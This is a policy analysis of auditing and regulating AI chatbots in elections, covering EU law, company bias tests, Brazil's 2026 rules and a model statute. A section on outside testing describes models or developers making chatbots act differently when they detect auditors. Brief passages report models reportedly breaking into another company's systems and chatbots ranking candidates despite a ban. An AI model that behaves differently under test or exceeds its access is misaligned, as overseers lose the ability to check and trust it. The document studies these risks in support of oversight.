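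Black-box testing is much better at finding a slant than rare lies. A slant that a developer has trained into an assistant affects a large share of its political answers, and 1,000 pairs may be enough to expose it. Testing will probably miss a false polling date that appears once in 20,000 conversations, although it could still mislead 500 voters. Somebody has to search the real conversations to find it.

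### What outside testing cannot see

The arithmetic also holds only if the tests resemble real use. An assistant may remember months of earlier chats with a real user, but it has no such history with a simulated voter. An auditor who tests only the underlying model also cannot reproduce the private instructions that a campaign's chatbot runs on.

A system may also behave differently when someone is testing it. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A developer could similarly have its chatbot recognise an auditor's accounts and behave differently with them. A model might even change its behaviour during tests without the developer intending it. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could tell test conversations from real ones far better than chance, though not as well as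 people could.

| Gap | Record that would close it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers tailored to a real user | A sample of political conversations, with what the system had stored about the user | Developer |
| A campaign's private instructions | Every version of the instructions and approved material, with dates | Deployer |
| Different behaviour under test | Logged answers to ordinary users who asked the test questions | Developer |
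| A slant added in training | Guidance for the people who rated answers, and the company's own test results | Developer |
| An unannounced update | A change log, and the model version behind each conversation | Developer |

Most of these records don't include anything voters said, so an inspector could demand them routinely. Reading the conversations is harder to justify, because people tell chatbots about their health and families in the same chats where they discuss politics.

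### Searching conversations without reading them

An inspector can check a developer's chatbot conversations without taking copies of them. The inspector supplies a program that looks for one defined breach, such as a wrong polling date. The program runs on the developer's computers, and only the totals are sent out. The inspector also supplies the random numbers that select which conversations the program searches, so that the developer does not choose them.

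Companies already run similar analyses of conversations for their own purposes. In Anthropic's Clio system, described in 2024, a model summarises conversations, leaving out identifying details, then groups the summaries by subject and drops groups that are too small. In 2025 Aaron Chatterji and colleagues used automated classifiers to sort about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations by purpose, without any researcher reading them.

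Small totals can still expose someone. If a program reports one conversation about a certain candidate in a certain village, the neighbours may guess whose it was. Differential privacy, a standard protection, adds random noise to each total. If each person contributes one conversation, the noise is typically about 1/ε conversations, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, the total is typically off by about 10, which hardly affects a count of 10,000 but makes a count of 5 useless.

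An inspector also has to check that the log is complete. She can hold 300 conversations through ordinary-looking accounts and look for them in the log. If all of them are there, then by the same arithmetic as before, less than about 1% of conversations are missing, provided the developer could not recognise her accounts.

When breaches are rare, an AI judge will flag many lawful conversations, so the number of flagged conversations is not enough to settle an accusation. Someone has to read a few hundred of them. Sworn reviewers could do this on the developer's premises, with names and other personal details removed, and take away only their verdicts. Voters could also donate their own chats, but because donors are self-selected, these chats can prove that a breach happened but not how common breaches are.

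### Legal powers in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose, including to elections, and to pay for an independent audit every year. Regulators can demand data to check compliance. Since October 2025, approved researchers have also been able to apply for unpublished data they need to study these risks.

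The heaviest duties do not begin until four months after the European Commission designates a service. The law describes platforms and search engines, not chatbots. ChatGPT could qualify through its search function, for which OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users in 2025. Conversations that involve no search fit the law's categories less well.

Jurisdiction is another obstacle. Dutch regulators could not act when Meta made it hard for users to choose a feed without profiling, because Meta's EU base is in Ireland. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom went to a Dutch court instead, and the judge ordered Meta to change its apps or pay up to €5 million. A law on AI manipulation could likewise let voters' groups sue where the regulator has no authority. Rathenau Instituut's *Scrollend naar de stembus* (2026), a study for the Dutch parliament,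 recommends giving regulators, researchers and journalists better information about platforms.

The AI Act applies directly to AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists the powers the Commission's AI Office has had since 2 August 2026. The Office can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a general-purpose model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrections (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). Article 92 also allows it to appoint outside experts and ask for source code.

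The office has opened channels for public complaints and whistleblowers. A whistleblower may be the best hope in case E, since an employee could have seen the instructions to favour one party. Without such reports, the office may learn of problems late. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems.

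The powers over general-purpose models don't extend to everything a campaign builds on top of them. Overseeing those products is mostly the job of national authorities. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office was their single point of contact.

### The Code of Practice

Developers of the most advanced models must also address harmful manipulation, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 contains the details. It is voluntary but helps signatories show that they comply with the Act. It is separate from the code on labelling AI content that more than 180 organisations have signed.

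The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. Signatories have to test their models for it before release, report the results to the AI Office and continue monitoring after release. They generally have to use outside evaluators too, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

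This comes closer to political manipulation than anything in Article 5, because it does not require proof that a voter suffered significant harm. But the code sets no limit on how persuasive a model may be. Each company defines its own risk levels and explains why it accepts them, so an auditor can fault the reasoning or the tests but has no numerical limit to enforce. The duties to test and report are in the code's chapter on safety and security, which applies only to the most advanced models, unlike the chapters on transparency and copyright, which apply to general-purpose models of every size. The small Llama model that researchers made about as persuasive as GPT-4o would be far from advanced enough to be covered by those duties.

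OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. xAI, which makes Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, but both must still comply with the Act.

### What the companies forbid and what they test

The companies' own rules differ on whether a campaign may use their models at all.

| Company | Rule on political use | Published test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans political campaigning and lobbying as well as election interference (October 2025) | Political bias in answers to about 500 prompts on 100 topics |
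| Anthropic | Bans deception, disruption of elections, and voter targeting, but no longer all campaign content (September 2025) | Even-handedness on 1,350 pairs of prompts with opposing politics |
| Google | Bans misleading claims about democratic processes made in order to deceive (December 2024) | Manipulative cues and their effects in nine experiments |

OpenAI's rule would forbid even the honest campaign chatbot of case A. Anthropic's would presumably allow it, unless texting people identified as undecided counts as voter targeting. Because these rules are terms of service, the usual penalty is a closed account, and outsiders cannot tell how often that happens. A law could require each company to publish how many political accounts it closed and under which rule.

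Developers' promises about their chatbots' answers are easier to test. Before the 2024 US election, OpenAI announced that it had told ChatGPT not to recommend candidates even when users explicitly asked. Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tried usually gave a recommendation when pressed, and the Dutch authority found that such safeguards often failed.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. But most responses have nothing to do with politics. If 5% are political, the low end of Jonathan Nagler's range, then up to 0.2% of political responses could show signs of bias, or 20,000 in every 10 million. A rule should require companies to report bias as a share of political conversations.

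Anthropic's test, published a month later, compared how fully and readily a model argued each side of an issue. It rated Claude Opus 4.1 even-handed in 95% of prompt pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%, Grok 4 in 96%, GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic used Claude as the judge, but it released the prompts and method for others to check, and two rivals scored higher than its own model. The Dutch results reveal a weakness in this design. Because the test compares two sides, a chatbot that never recommended a centre party could still score well.

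AI developers take different approaches to testing for manipulation. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under its main safety framework and left political misuse to be handled by its usage rules. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025. An auditor would struggle to compare companies that measure different things, so a regulator has good reason to set a common test.

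### Who hires the auditor

The United States has no equivalent of Article 92. It has a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with the White House in September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

In December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. None of the dated commitments mentions elections or manipulation, so an auditor could fulfil the contract without asking a model any political questions. Mistral, whose chatbot was in the Dutch test, is not a signatory.

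An auditor whose client can replace it has a reason to be lenient. Esther Duflo and colleagues measured this effect in a 2013 study of factories in Gujarat, India, that had to hire private firms to check their pollution. For a random selection of factories, the researchers assigned the auditor, paid it a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of its readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

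The Digital Services Act only partly protects auditors' independence. It bars auditors who have recently sold the company related services, forbids fees that depend on the result and limits an auditor to ten consecutive years, but the company still chooses and pays its auditor. For AI, the regulator could pick the auditor from an approved list, charge the developer a fixed fee and repeat a random part of each test. A regulator controlled by the governing party might pick a partisan auditor, so opposition parties should have a say in who gets on the list, and the auditor should publish its questions after the election.

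### Models that anyone can download

If an operator runs a downloaded model on its own machine, the developer has no logs and cannot close an account. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens notes that downloadable models are becoming easier to run and are catching up with proprietary ones.

Open-weight models are easier to audit in one respect, because anyone can examine the internals and the file does not change, so another laboratory can repeat a test exactly. But an operator can retrain the model on a party's material in an afternoon, and the audit of the original is then little evidence of how the new version behaves.

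The duty to keep records therefore has to fall on the deployer. A campaign that uses a downloaded model should keep a copy of the exact version it used, the instructions it gave the model, and the model's conversations. Before sending the first message, it should also give the election authority a digital fingerprint of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. An inspector can then check that the model she tests is the one voters talked to. Covert operators will not register anything, so an inspector has to rely on platform data and payments to investigate them.

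## Brazil's 2026 election rules in practice

An inspector can catch a breach of Brazil's rules for the October 2026 elections with almost none of this access, because anyone with a free account can ask a chatbot whom to vote for and read the answer.

The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) organises Brazil's elections and judges disputes about them. It approved the rules unanimously on 2 March, seven months before the first round. Its *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) amends older rules on election advertising, and the combined text puts four main restrictions on AI.

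- Companies that offer AI systems may not rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates or parties, even if a user asks them to. They also may not give opinions or favour anyone "directly or indirectly".
- Nobody may use a deepfake in election advertising to help or harm a candidacy. This ban dates from 2024 and covers synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a person, whether alive, dead or invented. The person's consent makes no difference.
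- Election advertising with AI-made images or sound must carry a prominent notice that names the technology. The TSE introduced this duty in 2024 too.
- From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, nobody may publish, repost or pay to promote new AI-made content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure. A label does not make it lawful.

Justice Nunes Marques, who drafted the resolution and later became the court's president, said the chatbot rule was meant to keep algorithms from interfering in how people decide their vote. The blackout was meant to prevent unwelcome surprises at the most critical moment. It covers only new content about candidates and public figures, which makes it narrower than many descriptions suggest. A labelled AI video of a candidate posted the week before it begins may stay online.

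A separate rule bans boosting by bots, so parties and candidates have to do their own promotion. Justice Dias Toffoli said at a seminar in July that the ban applies whether or not the content is true, according to the court's bulletin, TSE (2026). An inspector therefore doesn't have to check whether the posts by the 5,000 fake citizens in case C are true. But the March resolution orders the removal of a fake or automated profile only if it has repeatedly committed electoral crimes or spread claims that the electoral courts have found false. Fake citizens who post only true statements could break the boosting ban and still keep their accounts, unless the platform chose to delete them.

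### What the rules catch and what they miss

None of the four restrictions requires proof that a voter's reasoning was impaired or that anyone changed their mind. The tradeoff is that each covers some harmless conduct and misses some harmful conduct.

| Rule | What an inspector has to establish | Harmless conduct it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking or recommending | What the chatbot answered | Listing candidates in the order of a published poll | Warmer wording for one party, unless someone can prove indirect favouring |
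| No deepfakes | That the image or voice is synthetic and is there to help or harm a candidacy | An obvious joke, or an avatar whose owner agreed to it | Deception in writing |
| Labels | That AI made the images or sound and there is no notice | An unlabelled illustration that misleads nobody | Any AI-written text |
| Blackout | When the content first appeared and whom it shows | An accurate AI translation of a candidate's speech in her own voice | A fake released four days before the vote |

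Only part of the chatbot rule is easy to check. An inspector can see on the screen whether an answer ranks candidates, but proving that it "indirectly" favours one of them is hard for the same reason that proving manipulation is hard. The secretly partisan assistant in case E breaches the ban on indirect favouring, but an inspector would need a large audit to show it.

The same wording may also prohibit case A, the honest campaign chatbot, since a campaign with a chatbot on its website is arguably offering an AI system that recommends a candidate. This was probably unintended. The 2024 rules let campaigns use labelled chatbots to talk to voters, as long as the chatbots do not impersonate the candidate or another real person.

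The rule bars chatbots from telling Brazilians which party is closest to their views, so voters lose some useful help. Atkinson and Saproza's German study suggests that such advice helps the least informed voters most. *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* (Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2026), from civil-society groups, nevertheless welcomes the rule. It argues that people tend to trust these answers and receive them in private, so nobody else can spot an error or a bias. It cites a survey in which 9.7% of Brazilians used chatbots as a source of information.

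### Three groups test the chatbots

In April, the news agency AFP asked chatbots who the best candidates would be, and ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all ranked politicians, according to its report *Chatbots at the ballot box* (The Star, 2026). ChatGPT called Tarcísio de Freitas and Romeu Zema the "technically" best options, although Tarcísio, the governor of São Paulo, had ruled out running for president.

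In the same month, Data Privacy Brasil and Aláfia Lab, two research organisations, put 14 identical prompts to five chatbots. Bahia Notícias' *Chatbots de IA ignoram normas do TSE e tentam influenciar eleitores* (2026) reports that four of the chatbots readily produced rankings of the best candidates on subjects such as the economy. Meta AI sometimes avoided a direct ranking but changed the order of the names from one answer to the next.

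The Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) has the only figures from before and after the rule. It asked seven chatbots questions about the presidency and five governorships in March, before the resolution appeared, and again in May. It used a new free account on each service and a new conversation for each question. The percentages below, from the second edition of ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026), show the share of each chatbot's answers that ranked or prioritised candidates.

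| Chatbot | ITS Rio, March | AFP and the two research groups, April | ITS Rio, May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | Inconsistent (one test) | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | Ranked in both tests | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | Ranked in both tests | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | Not reported | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | Ranked in both tests | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | Not reported | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | Ranked (one test) | 36% |
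| Average | 66% | | 78% |

ITS Rio points out that the average rose after the rule took effect, the opposite of what the court wanted. Meta AI accounts for the whole rise, and without it the average fell slightly, from 77% to 74%. Meta had switched its assistant to a new family of models in early April, which may explain the jump better than anything the court did. The samples are also tiny: most of the percentages fit 11 answers per chatbot, so a single answer moves a score by 9 points. This is not enough evidence to conclude that the rule backfired, but most chatbots were still ranking candidates two months after it took effect.

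How serious this is depends on what counts as ranking. ITS Rio found the resolution's four verbs unclear and had no settled case law, so it counted every ranking as a breach, whatever the criterion. In May, Claude declined to name a best presidential candidate and then described the main contenders and their standing in the polls. Such a list is a breach on ITS Rio's reading, although newspapers print the same information every week. Grok gave what it called a practical recommendation to consider Ronaldo Caiado as the candidate with the best proven record of reducing violence, which is a breach on any reading. ITS Rio counted both kinds of answer the same way in its percentages.

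Some of the worst answers used poor sources or got facts wrong. Asked for the best candidate for governor of São Paulo, Perplexity named Tarcísio as the "strongest" and cited his 82.5% chance on Polymarket, a foreign betting site. Brazil had banned trading in election contracts the month before. Few of the chatbots mentioned candidates from the smallest parties. AFP also found that Grok authenticated a fake picture of Flávio Bolsonaro, the son of former president Jair Bolsonaro, with a banker under investigation, and supplied a date for the meeting.

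The tests provide no evidence that the chatbots all favoured the same side. In AFP's test, President Lula ranked between second and fifth, and Flávio Bolsonaro ranked last or did not appear. A month later, Perplexity's answers reported that prediction markets had Flávio ahead.

OpenAI told AFP that it trains ChatGPT not to favour candidates and continues to refine its models. Google said that Gemini's answers respond to users' prompts and do not necessarily reflect the company's views. Google's defence is weak because the rule applies even to answers that users ask for. AFP could not reach X.

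### OpenAI's compliance plan

The resolution also requires internet companies to file compliance plans with deadlines and measurable indicators. OpenAI's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) is dated 16 August, seven weeks before the first round.

For elections, OpenAI relies on several layers of safeguards: training the model to refuse or redirect certain requests, usage policies, automated detection of misuse, and human review of reported cases. The training follows OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The plan cites a version from December 2025, so those rules already existed when ChatGPT ranked candidates in 91% of its answers in May. A general instruction to be objective was clearly not enough to prevent this, though OpenAI may have strengthened the other layers since.

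The behaviour rules are also in tension with the Brazilian ban. They tell the model not to avoid a subject just because it is politically sensitive, but the safest way to obey the court is to refuse any question that touches on a choice between candidates.

The plan leaves two gaps. OpenAI accepts no responsibility for political content that outside apps display inside ChatGPT, including rankings of candidates. An inspector would have to pursue the app's maker, even though voters would see the ranking in ChatGPT. OpenAI also argues that the court's requirements on coordinated inauthentic behaviour do not apply to ChatGPT because it is not a social network. That is reasonable for requirements about accounts, but OpenAI's reports describe operators who used ChatGPT to write posts for social networks.

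The public version omits some details about safeguards and enforcement teams, which only the court may see. This keeps the details from people who want to evade the safeguards, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking them.

### What counts as a deepfake

Courts have applied the deepfake ban far more often than the chatbot rule. Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* (2026) describes a study that found 403 electoral court decisions about deepfakes since 2020, with an increase of 356% in 2026. The number of deepfakes may not have grown at that rate, because the number of decisions also depends on the election calendar and on how readily rivals complain.

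Judges have disagreed about whether a deepfake has to be believable to break election rules. In the 2024 race for mayor of Fortaleza, Evandro Leitão, the eventual winner, posted a TikTok video in which AI versions of Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo endorsed him. The regional court cancelled his fine because it thought such a video could neither help nor harm a candidacy. Leitão argued that the video was an obvious, crudely edited joke and that Brazil's Supreme Court protects satire.

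The dispute was over two parts of one article. The opening sentence prohibits fabricated content that spreads demonstrably false facts and could harm the balance of the election. The next paragraph prohibits deepfakes that aim to help or harm a candidacy, and doesn't mention falsehood or potential harm. Leitão read the paragraph as subject to the conditions in the opening sentence, but the electoral court disagreed. One of its judges restored the fine, and on 8 May 2026 the full court unanimously upheld that decision in TSE's *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026). The court called the ban "objective", so nobody has to prove that the video could mislead a voter.

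This reading makes the inspector's work much easier because she only has to show that the voices were synthetic and the purpose was electoral. It also rules out humour as a defence. The comedian's shopping-channel video in case D would probably be unlawful in Brazil if a court treated it as election advertising, whereas American judges have struck down narrower laws because they burdened satire.

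After the ruling, the court debated deepfakes again on 18 August (Richter, *TSE debate combate à disseminação de deepfake nas eleições*, 2026). On 1 September it considered the ban again, in a judgment that could affect over 50 cases, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026). Those cases include videos that simulate political endorsements or report polls nobody conducted. At the end of September, days before the vote, *Como a Justiça Eleitoral está aplicando as novas regras de IA?* (Archegas, 2026) still described unprecedented interpretations of the AI rules and difficulties in applying them.

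The wording of the rules causes part of the trouble. In *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*, the election lawyers Coura, Liz and Gomes argue that it treats similar content inconsistently. A deepfake used to mean an altered recording of a real person, but generative AI can now produce the same result without any original video. If a campaign properly labels an AI video of an invented nurse praising its candidate, the labelling rule suggests that the video is lawful. The deepfake ban suggests that it is unlawful, because the ban covers invented people and makes no exception for labels.

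Avatars approved by the people they depict are another hard case. If Jair Bolsonaro, who is barred from running for office, approved a clearly labelled AI avatar of himself endorsing his son, no voter would be misled about whom he supports. The words "even with authorization" seem to prohibit the video anyway. A court would allow it if the test were whether voters could be deceived, but not if it followed the Leitão ruling. A drafter who wants to ban only deception should leave out "even with authorization", though inspectors will then have to judge how convincing each video is.

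### Penalties and the burden of proof

Leitão's fine was R$15,000, or about US$3,000. The elections law allows fines of R$5,000 to R$30,000 for this kind of breach, which is a minor campaign expense for a serious candidate in a large city. The final decision in this case came more than 18 months after the vote, and appeals over videos from the 2026 campaign could take as long.

A companion resolution, TSE (2026), classifies the unlawful use of synthetic content as misuse of the media and, depending on the circumstances, as abuse of political or economic power. Such a finding can remove a politician from office and bar them from running for eight years. These penalties probably deter candidates more than the fine does, but they don't reach anonymous accounts or foreign companies.

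The chatbot rule has no set penalty. In Courthouse News' *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice*, election lawyer Fernando Neisser says the electoral court may explain how to apply the law but cannot create a new penalty or offence. Another lawyer, Diogo Rais, told AFP that the court could impose a daily fine, though its amount is not fixed in advance and a company could challenge it. Federal prosecutors have added ITS Rio's May results to the file of one of their proceedings, a step that could lead to action against a developer.

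To make deepfakes easier to prove, the March resolution lets a judge shift the burden of proof when technical difficulties would make it excessively hard for the complainant to show that content is unlawful. The accused must then explain how and at which stages AI was used, and show that the information is true. This suits a campaign that has the working files for its own video, but it is harsh on somebody who reposted a clip without knowing how it was made. A politician caught on a genuine recording could also call it a fake and leave the person who published it to prove otherwise. The judge must give reasons for shifting the burden, which offers some protection, but Boselli and colleagues still list the shift among the resolution's problems.

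### One court as legislator, inspector and judge

The advertising rules do not cover most private messages, because they exempt those that individuals send by consent, privately or in closed groups. A supporter may therefore forward a deepfake to her family's WhatsApp group. The exemption protects ordinary conversation, but a campaign cannot safely rely on it, because the companion resolution treats spreading falsehoods through messaging services to help a candidate as misuse of the media. Even so, an inspector could see such a message only if someone in the group reported it.

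Michelotti and Dourado (2026), in *Brazil Is Preparing for Its First Real AI Election*, list other gaps, including AI companions and small AI firms with no office in Brazil, some of which sell tools for making fake nude images. They object more strongly to the concentration of power. Because Congress has not passed a general AI law, the electoral court has become the country's AI regulator by default. It writes the rules, enforces them and hears the appeals. Three of its seven judges also sit on the Supreme Court, and Michelotti and Dourado doubt that the judges have the technical expertise. In August the court set up a council of specialists from ten fields to advise its president (TSE, 2026). The council may help with expertise, but it does not reduce the concentration of power.

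Neisser also worried that the court's ties to AI companies were too weak. The court has had agreements with the large social networks since 2018, but in March it had none with OpenAI, and he did not expect one in time for the election. OpenAI's compliance plan goes further than he predicted, but it is not a tested routine for carrying out orders. A researcher at ITS Rio said developers would struggle to build a separate version of a model for one country's election season.

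The best argument for the system is its speed. Neisser said that the electoral courts can have content taken down in one or two hours, while ordinary courts might need a month. Judges can also act without a complaint. If a fake video is released two days before a vote, an order within hours matters far more than the size of a later fine. Justice Floriano de Azevedo Marques made a similar case for prevention in June, according to Coutinho's *TSE aposta em cooperação com plataformas e restrições a conteúdo sintético* (2026).

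Acting quickly helps much less against chatbots, because there is no single post to remove. The court would have to order a company to change how its system answers millions of people, then test whether it had done so. Brazil's rule made breaches easy enough for journalists to find in an afternoon, but it did not define exactly which answers are unlawful or set the fine for giving them. A country that copies the rule should settle both before the campaign starts.

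## Writing the full rule, proving a breach and choosing the penalty

A drafter can avoid the gaps in Brazil's chatbot rule by basing a rule on verifiable facts and fixing the penalty in advance. The model rule below suits a country whose courts weigh a limit on speech against its purpose, as European courts do. Its numbers are illustrative.

### The model rule

1. Conduct. No one may use an AI system to address voters about an election (a) under the identity of a person who does not exist or does not control the account, in order to mislead voters about who is speaking; (b) through a realistic imitation of a real person's face or voice without that person's consent; or (c) by stating as fact something that a public record contradicts about how, when or where to vote, who is standing, or how a candidate voted in office.
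2. Scale. Clause 1 applies if one controller runs more than ten such accounts or reaches more than 1,000 people (or 1% of the district's registered voters, if that is fewer). The count covers all the controller's accounts, vendors and platforms, but not artificial views.
3. Period. Clause 1 applies from 90 days before the vote until the polls close.
4. Knowledge. The controller must have known of the deception, consciously ignored a serious risk of it, or let it continue for more than 24 hours after receiving proof.
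5. Exceptions. Clause 1 does not cover satire that a reasonable viewer would recognise, news and research that do not present the material as genuine, private conversations between individuals, or one unpaid person's pseudonymous account.
6. Records. Anyone who uses AI to send more than 10,000 election messages in a month must publish the system's instructions and approved claims. They must also keep the transcripts, model version, sending records and payments until two years after the vote.
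7. General assistants. A developer with more than a million monthly users in the country may not knowingly give its assistant a political slant, or leave one in place, without telling them. If an independent test finds a gap of more than 5 percentage points in how the assistant treats two parties, the developer must show the inspector its training records.
8. Penalty. A breach of clause 1 costs $15 for each person reached. A breach of clause 6 costs up to the same amount per recipient, and a breach of clause 7 up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

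Clause 1(a) is worded similarly to Singapore's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act* (2020), under which it also matters who controls an account, whom the account claims to represent and whether the aim is to mislead.

Clause 2 keeps the ten-account limit, which covered the consultant with 300 fake residents. The 1,000-person limit excludes small disputes, while the alternative limit of 1% of registered voters protects small districts. In a district with 20,000 registered voters, 1% is 200 people, so the rule would cover a chatbot that lies to 500 people in a council race. A campaign can check these counts itself, so the rule avoids the vagueness that was one reason Hawaii's deepfake law failed.

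According to WashU Law's *Political Media*, US state laws on AI in political advertising typically begin to apply 60 to 120 days before an election. Ninety days is in the middle of that range and covers the weeks when persuasion has the least time to fade before the vote. Clauses 6 and 7 apply all year because a slanted assistant can influence the same voter for months.

The knowledge requirement is stricter than Minnesota's, which is met if a person "reasonably should know" an item is a deepfake (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law*, 2026). Minnesota's wording could cover someone who carelessly reposts a clip. The 24-hour limit gives a campaign time to check the record and correct its chatbot's instructions.

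Exceptions have to describe conduct. A Georgia bill exempted "activities protected by the First Amendment". Stewart and Littau call this circular because a speaker would need a court ruling to know whether the exemption applied. Clause 5 exempts satire from labelling, but the exemption does not protect someone else who reposts it as genuine.

The European Union makes political advertising firms keep their records for seven years. Chat transcripts contain voters' opinions, so a shorter period is safer. Two years would have covered the Leitão appeal in Brazil, which ended more than 18 months after the vote.

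The 5-point trigger in clause 7 assumes a paired test with 1,000 pairs of invented voters. If the assistant treats the two voters differently in 30% of the pairs, the standard error of the gap is √300 / 1,000, or about 1.7 points, so chance alone will rarely produce a gap of 5 points.

The $15 figure is based on the price of a conversation, since researchers paid up to $3.68 to get one voter to talk to a chatbot. If a campaign values a conversation at about that much and expects inspectors to catch it one time in four, the fine per voter must exceed 4 × $3.68, or about $15, to make lying unprofitable. For the 10,000 voters in case B, the fine would be $150,000. The turnover limit for developers matches the maximum under the EU's political advertising rules, according to Freshfields' *Political Advertising Regulation (PAR)*.

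### A stricter and a looser version

The stricter version drops the scale, period and knowledge requirements. It exempts satire only if it is labelled, treats a 5-point gap between parties as a breach in itself, and bans any campaign chatbot more than twice as persuasive as a standard advertisement. Inspectors would win far more cases, but some would be against people who made honest mistakes or argued well.

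The looser version is for the United States, where clause 1(a) would probably fail. Texas indicted John Morgan Stafford for texts that seemed to come from a conservative campaign, under a law against misrepresenting the source of a campaign message. A state appeals court struck down that law in 2023, according to Stewart and Littau, even though the law applied only to people who acted knowingly. Texas had appealed to "common sense" to argue that the law was necessary and had offered no evidence.

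The looser version therefore bans only deliberate lies about voting procedures, posing as an election official or another campaign, and advertising by developers that presents a slanted assistant as neutral. It also requires people who pay for AI accounts or messages to disclose that they are doing so. This version is much more likely to survive in court, but it doesn't cover most false claims about candidates.

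The table assumes that each case happens in the last 90 days before a vote.

| Case | Model rule | Stricter version | Looser version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Accurate, disclosed chatbot | Lawful, with records if it sends over 10,000 messages | Breach if it exceeds the persuasion limit | Lawful |
| B. Same chatbot, false hospital vote | Breach if the campaign knew, ignored the risk or left the claim in after a correction | Breach, even if it was an honest mistake | Lawful, though the opponent may sue for defamation |
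| C. 5,000 fake citizens, true posts | Breach | Breach | Breach if someone paid for them and hid it |
| D. Satirical deepfake | Lawful for the comedian | Breach unless labelled | Lawful |
| E. Secretly partisan assistant | Breach if the developer knew of the slant | Breach if the gap exceeds 5 points | Breach if the developer advertised it as neutral |
| F. Volunteer with 200 messages | Lawful | Lawful unless she gets a recorded fact wrong | Lawful |

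Case A is uncomfortable because the chatbot stays lawful even if it wins over a tenth of the people it talks to. In a close race, the party with the better model could win without lying. That is unfair if the other party cannot afford a model as good, and a country might want to treat it as a campaign finance issue. But chatbots cost so little to run that a spending cap would hardly restrict them, and a cap on persuasion would reward campaigns for removing facts from what their chatbots say. Clause 6 at least lets rivals see the chatbot's claims and answer them.

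In case E, the developer's best defence is that the slant was an accident, as the distorted voting advice in the Netherlands may have been. Under clause 7, this defence holds until someone gives the developer the test results, after which the developer must correct or disclose the slant. A newspaper may also favour a party, but its readers usually know that it does.

A developer could keep the gap just under the 5-point trigger. The legislature could lower the trigger to 2 points, but an equally reliable test would need about 6,250 pairs (1,000 × (5/2)²), and more developers would face inspections over accidental slants. American developers could also claim that their assistants' answers are protected expression, since the Supreme Court treated a platform's ranking of posts that way in a 2024 case on social media.

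### Records, experiments and inference

Records can settle most of case B. The parliamentary roll call disproves the hospital story, the sending logs give the number of recipients, and the instructions show whether the campaign supplied the story. If the dispute is only over what a budget vote led to, the inspector should drop the case.

An experiment can show whether the chatbot invented the story by itself. The inspector runs the chatbot on the campaign's instructions and asks it about the hospital in 300 separate conversations. If it repeats the story in 240 of them, the campaign would have found the problem with a few minutes of testing, which is evidence that the campaign ignored the risk. Case E also depends on an experiment, the paired test in clause 7.

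Enforcers usually have to infer knowledge, as well as common control of accounts when there is no payment trail. A 17% chance that one operator runs a group of accounts, as in the earlier example without the shared server, would justify asking a platform for login records but nothing more. The 95% chance with the server could support a suspension or a fine, if measurements from known cases confirmed it. A criminal court should also require direct evidence of who gave the orders.

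The standard of proof for a fine should be higher than "more likely than not". If an authority fined everyone it thought 60% likely to be guilty, and its estimates were right, four in ten of those it fined would be innocent. Clear and convincing evidence, a standard between the ordinary civil and criminal ones, would suit a penalty on political speech better.

An operator who has to keep records should not gain by destroying them. Suppose a campaign has texted 200,000 people and deleted its transcripts, but 40 voters produce screenshots of the hospital story. If the phone company's logs confirm that the campaign sent those messages, the court could presume that the story was in the chatbot's instructions and let the campaign prove otherwise. The logs are needed because a rival could too easily forge screenshots.

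The presumption should cover only the missing fact, apply only to operators above the 10,000-message threshold, and never apply in a criminal trial. The European Union's advertising rules contain a narrower precedent. Under these rules, a firm that refuses a request for information because it does not hold the information, or because the request is excessive, has to demonstrate that this is the case.

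### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Speed | Proof required | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent order to remove a message | Hours or days | A plain contradiction with a record, or a clear fake | Silencing a lawful message just before the vote |
| Correction or disclosure | Hours or days | The same | An official version of a disputed fact |
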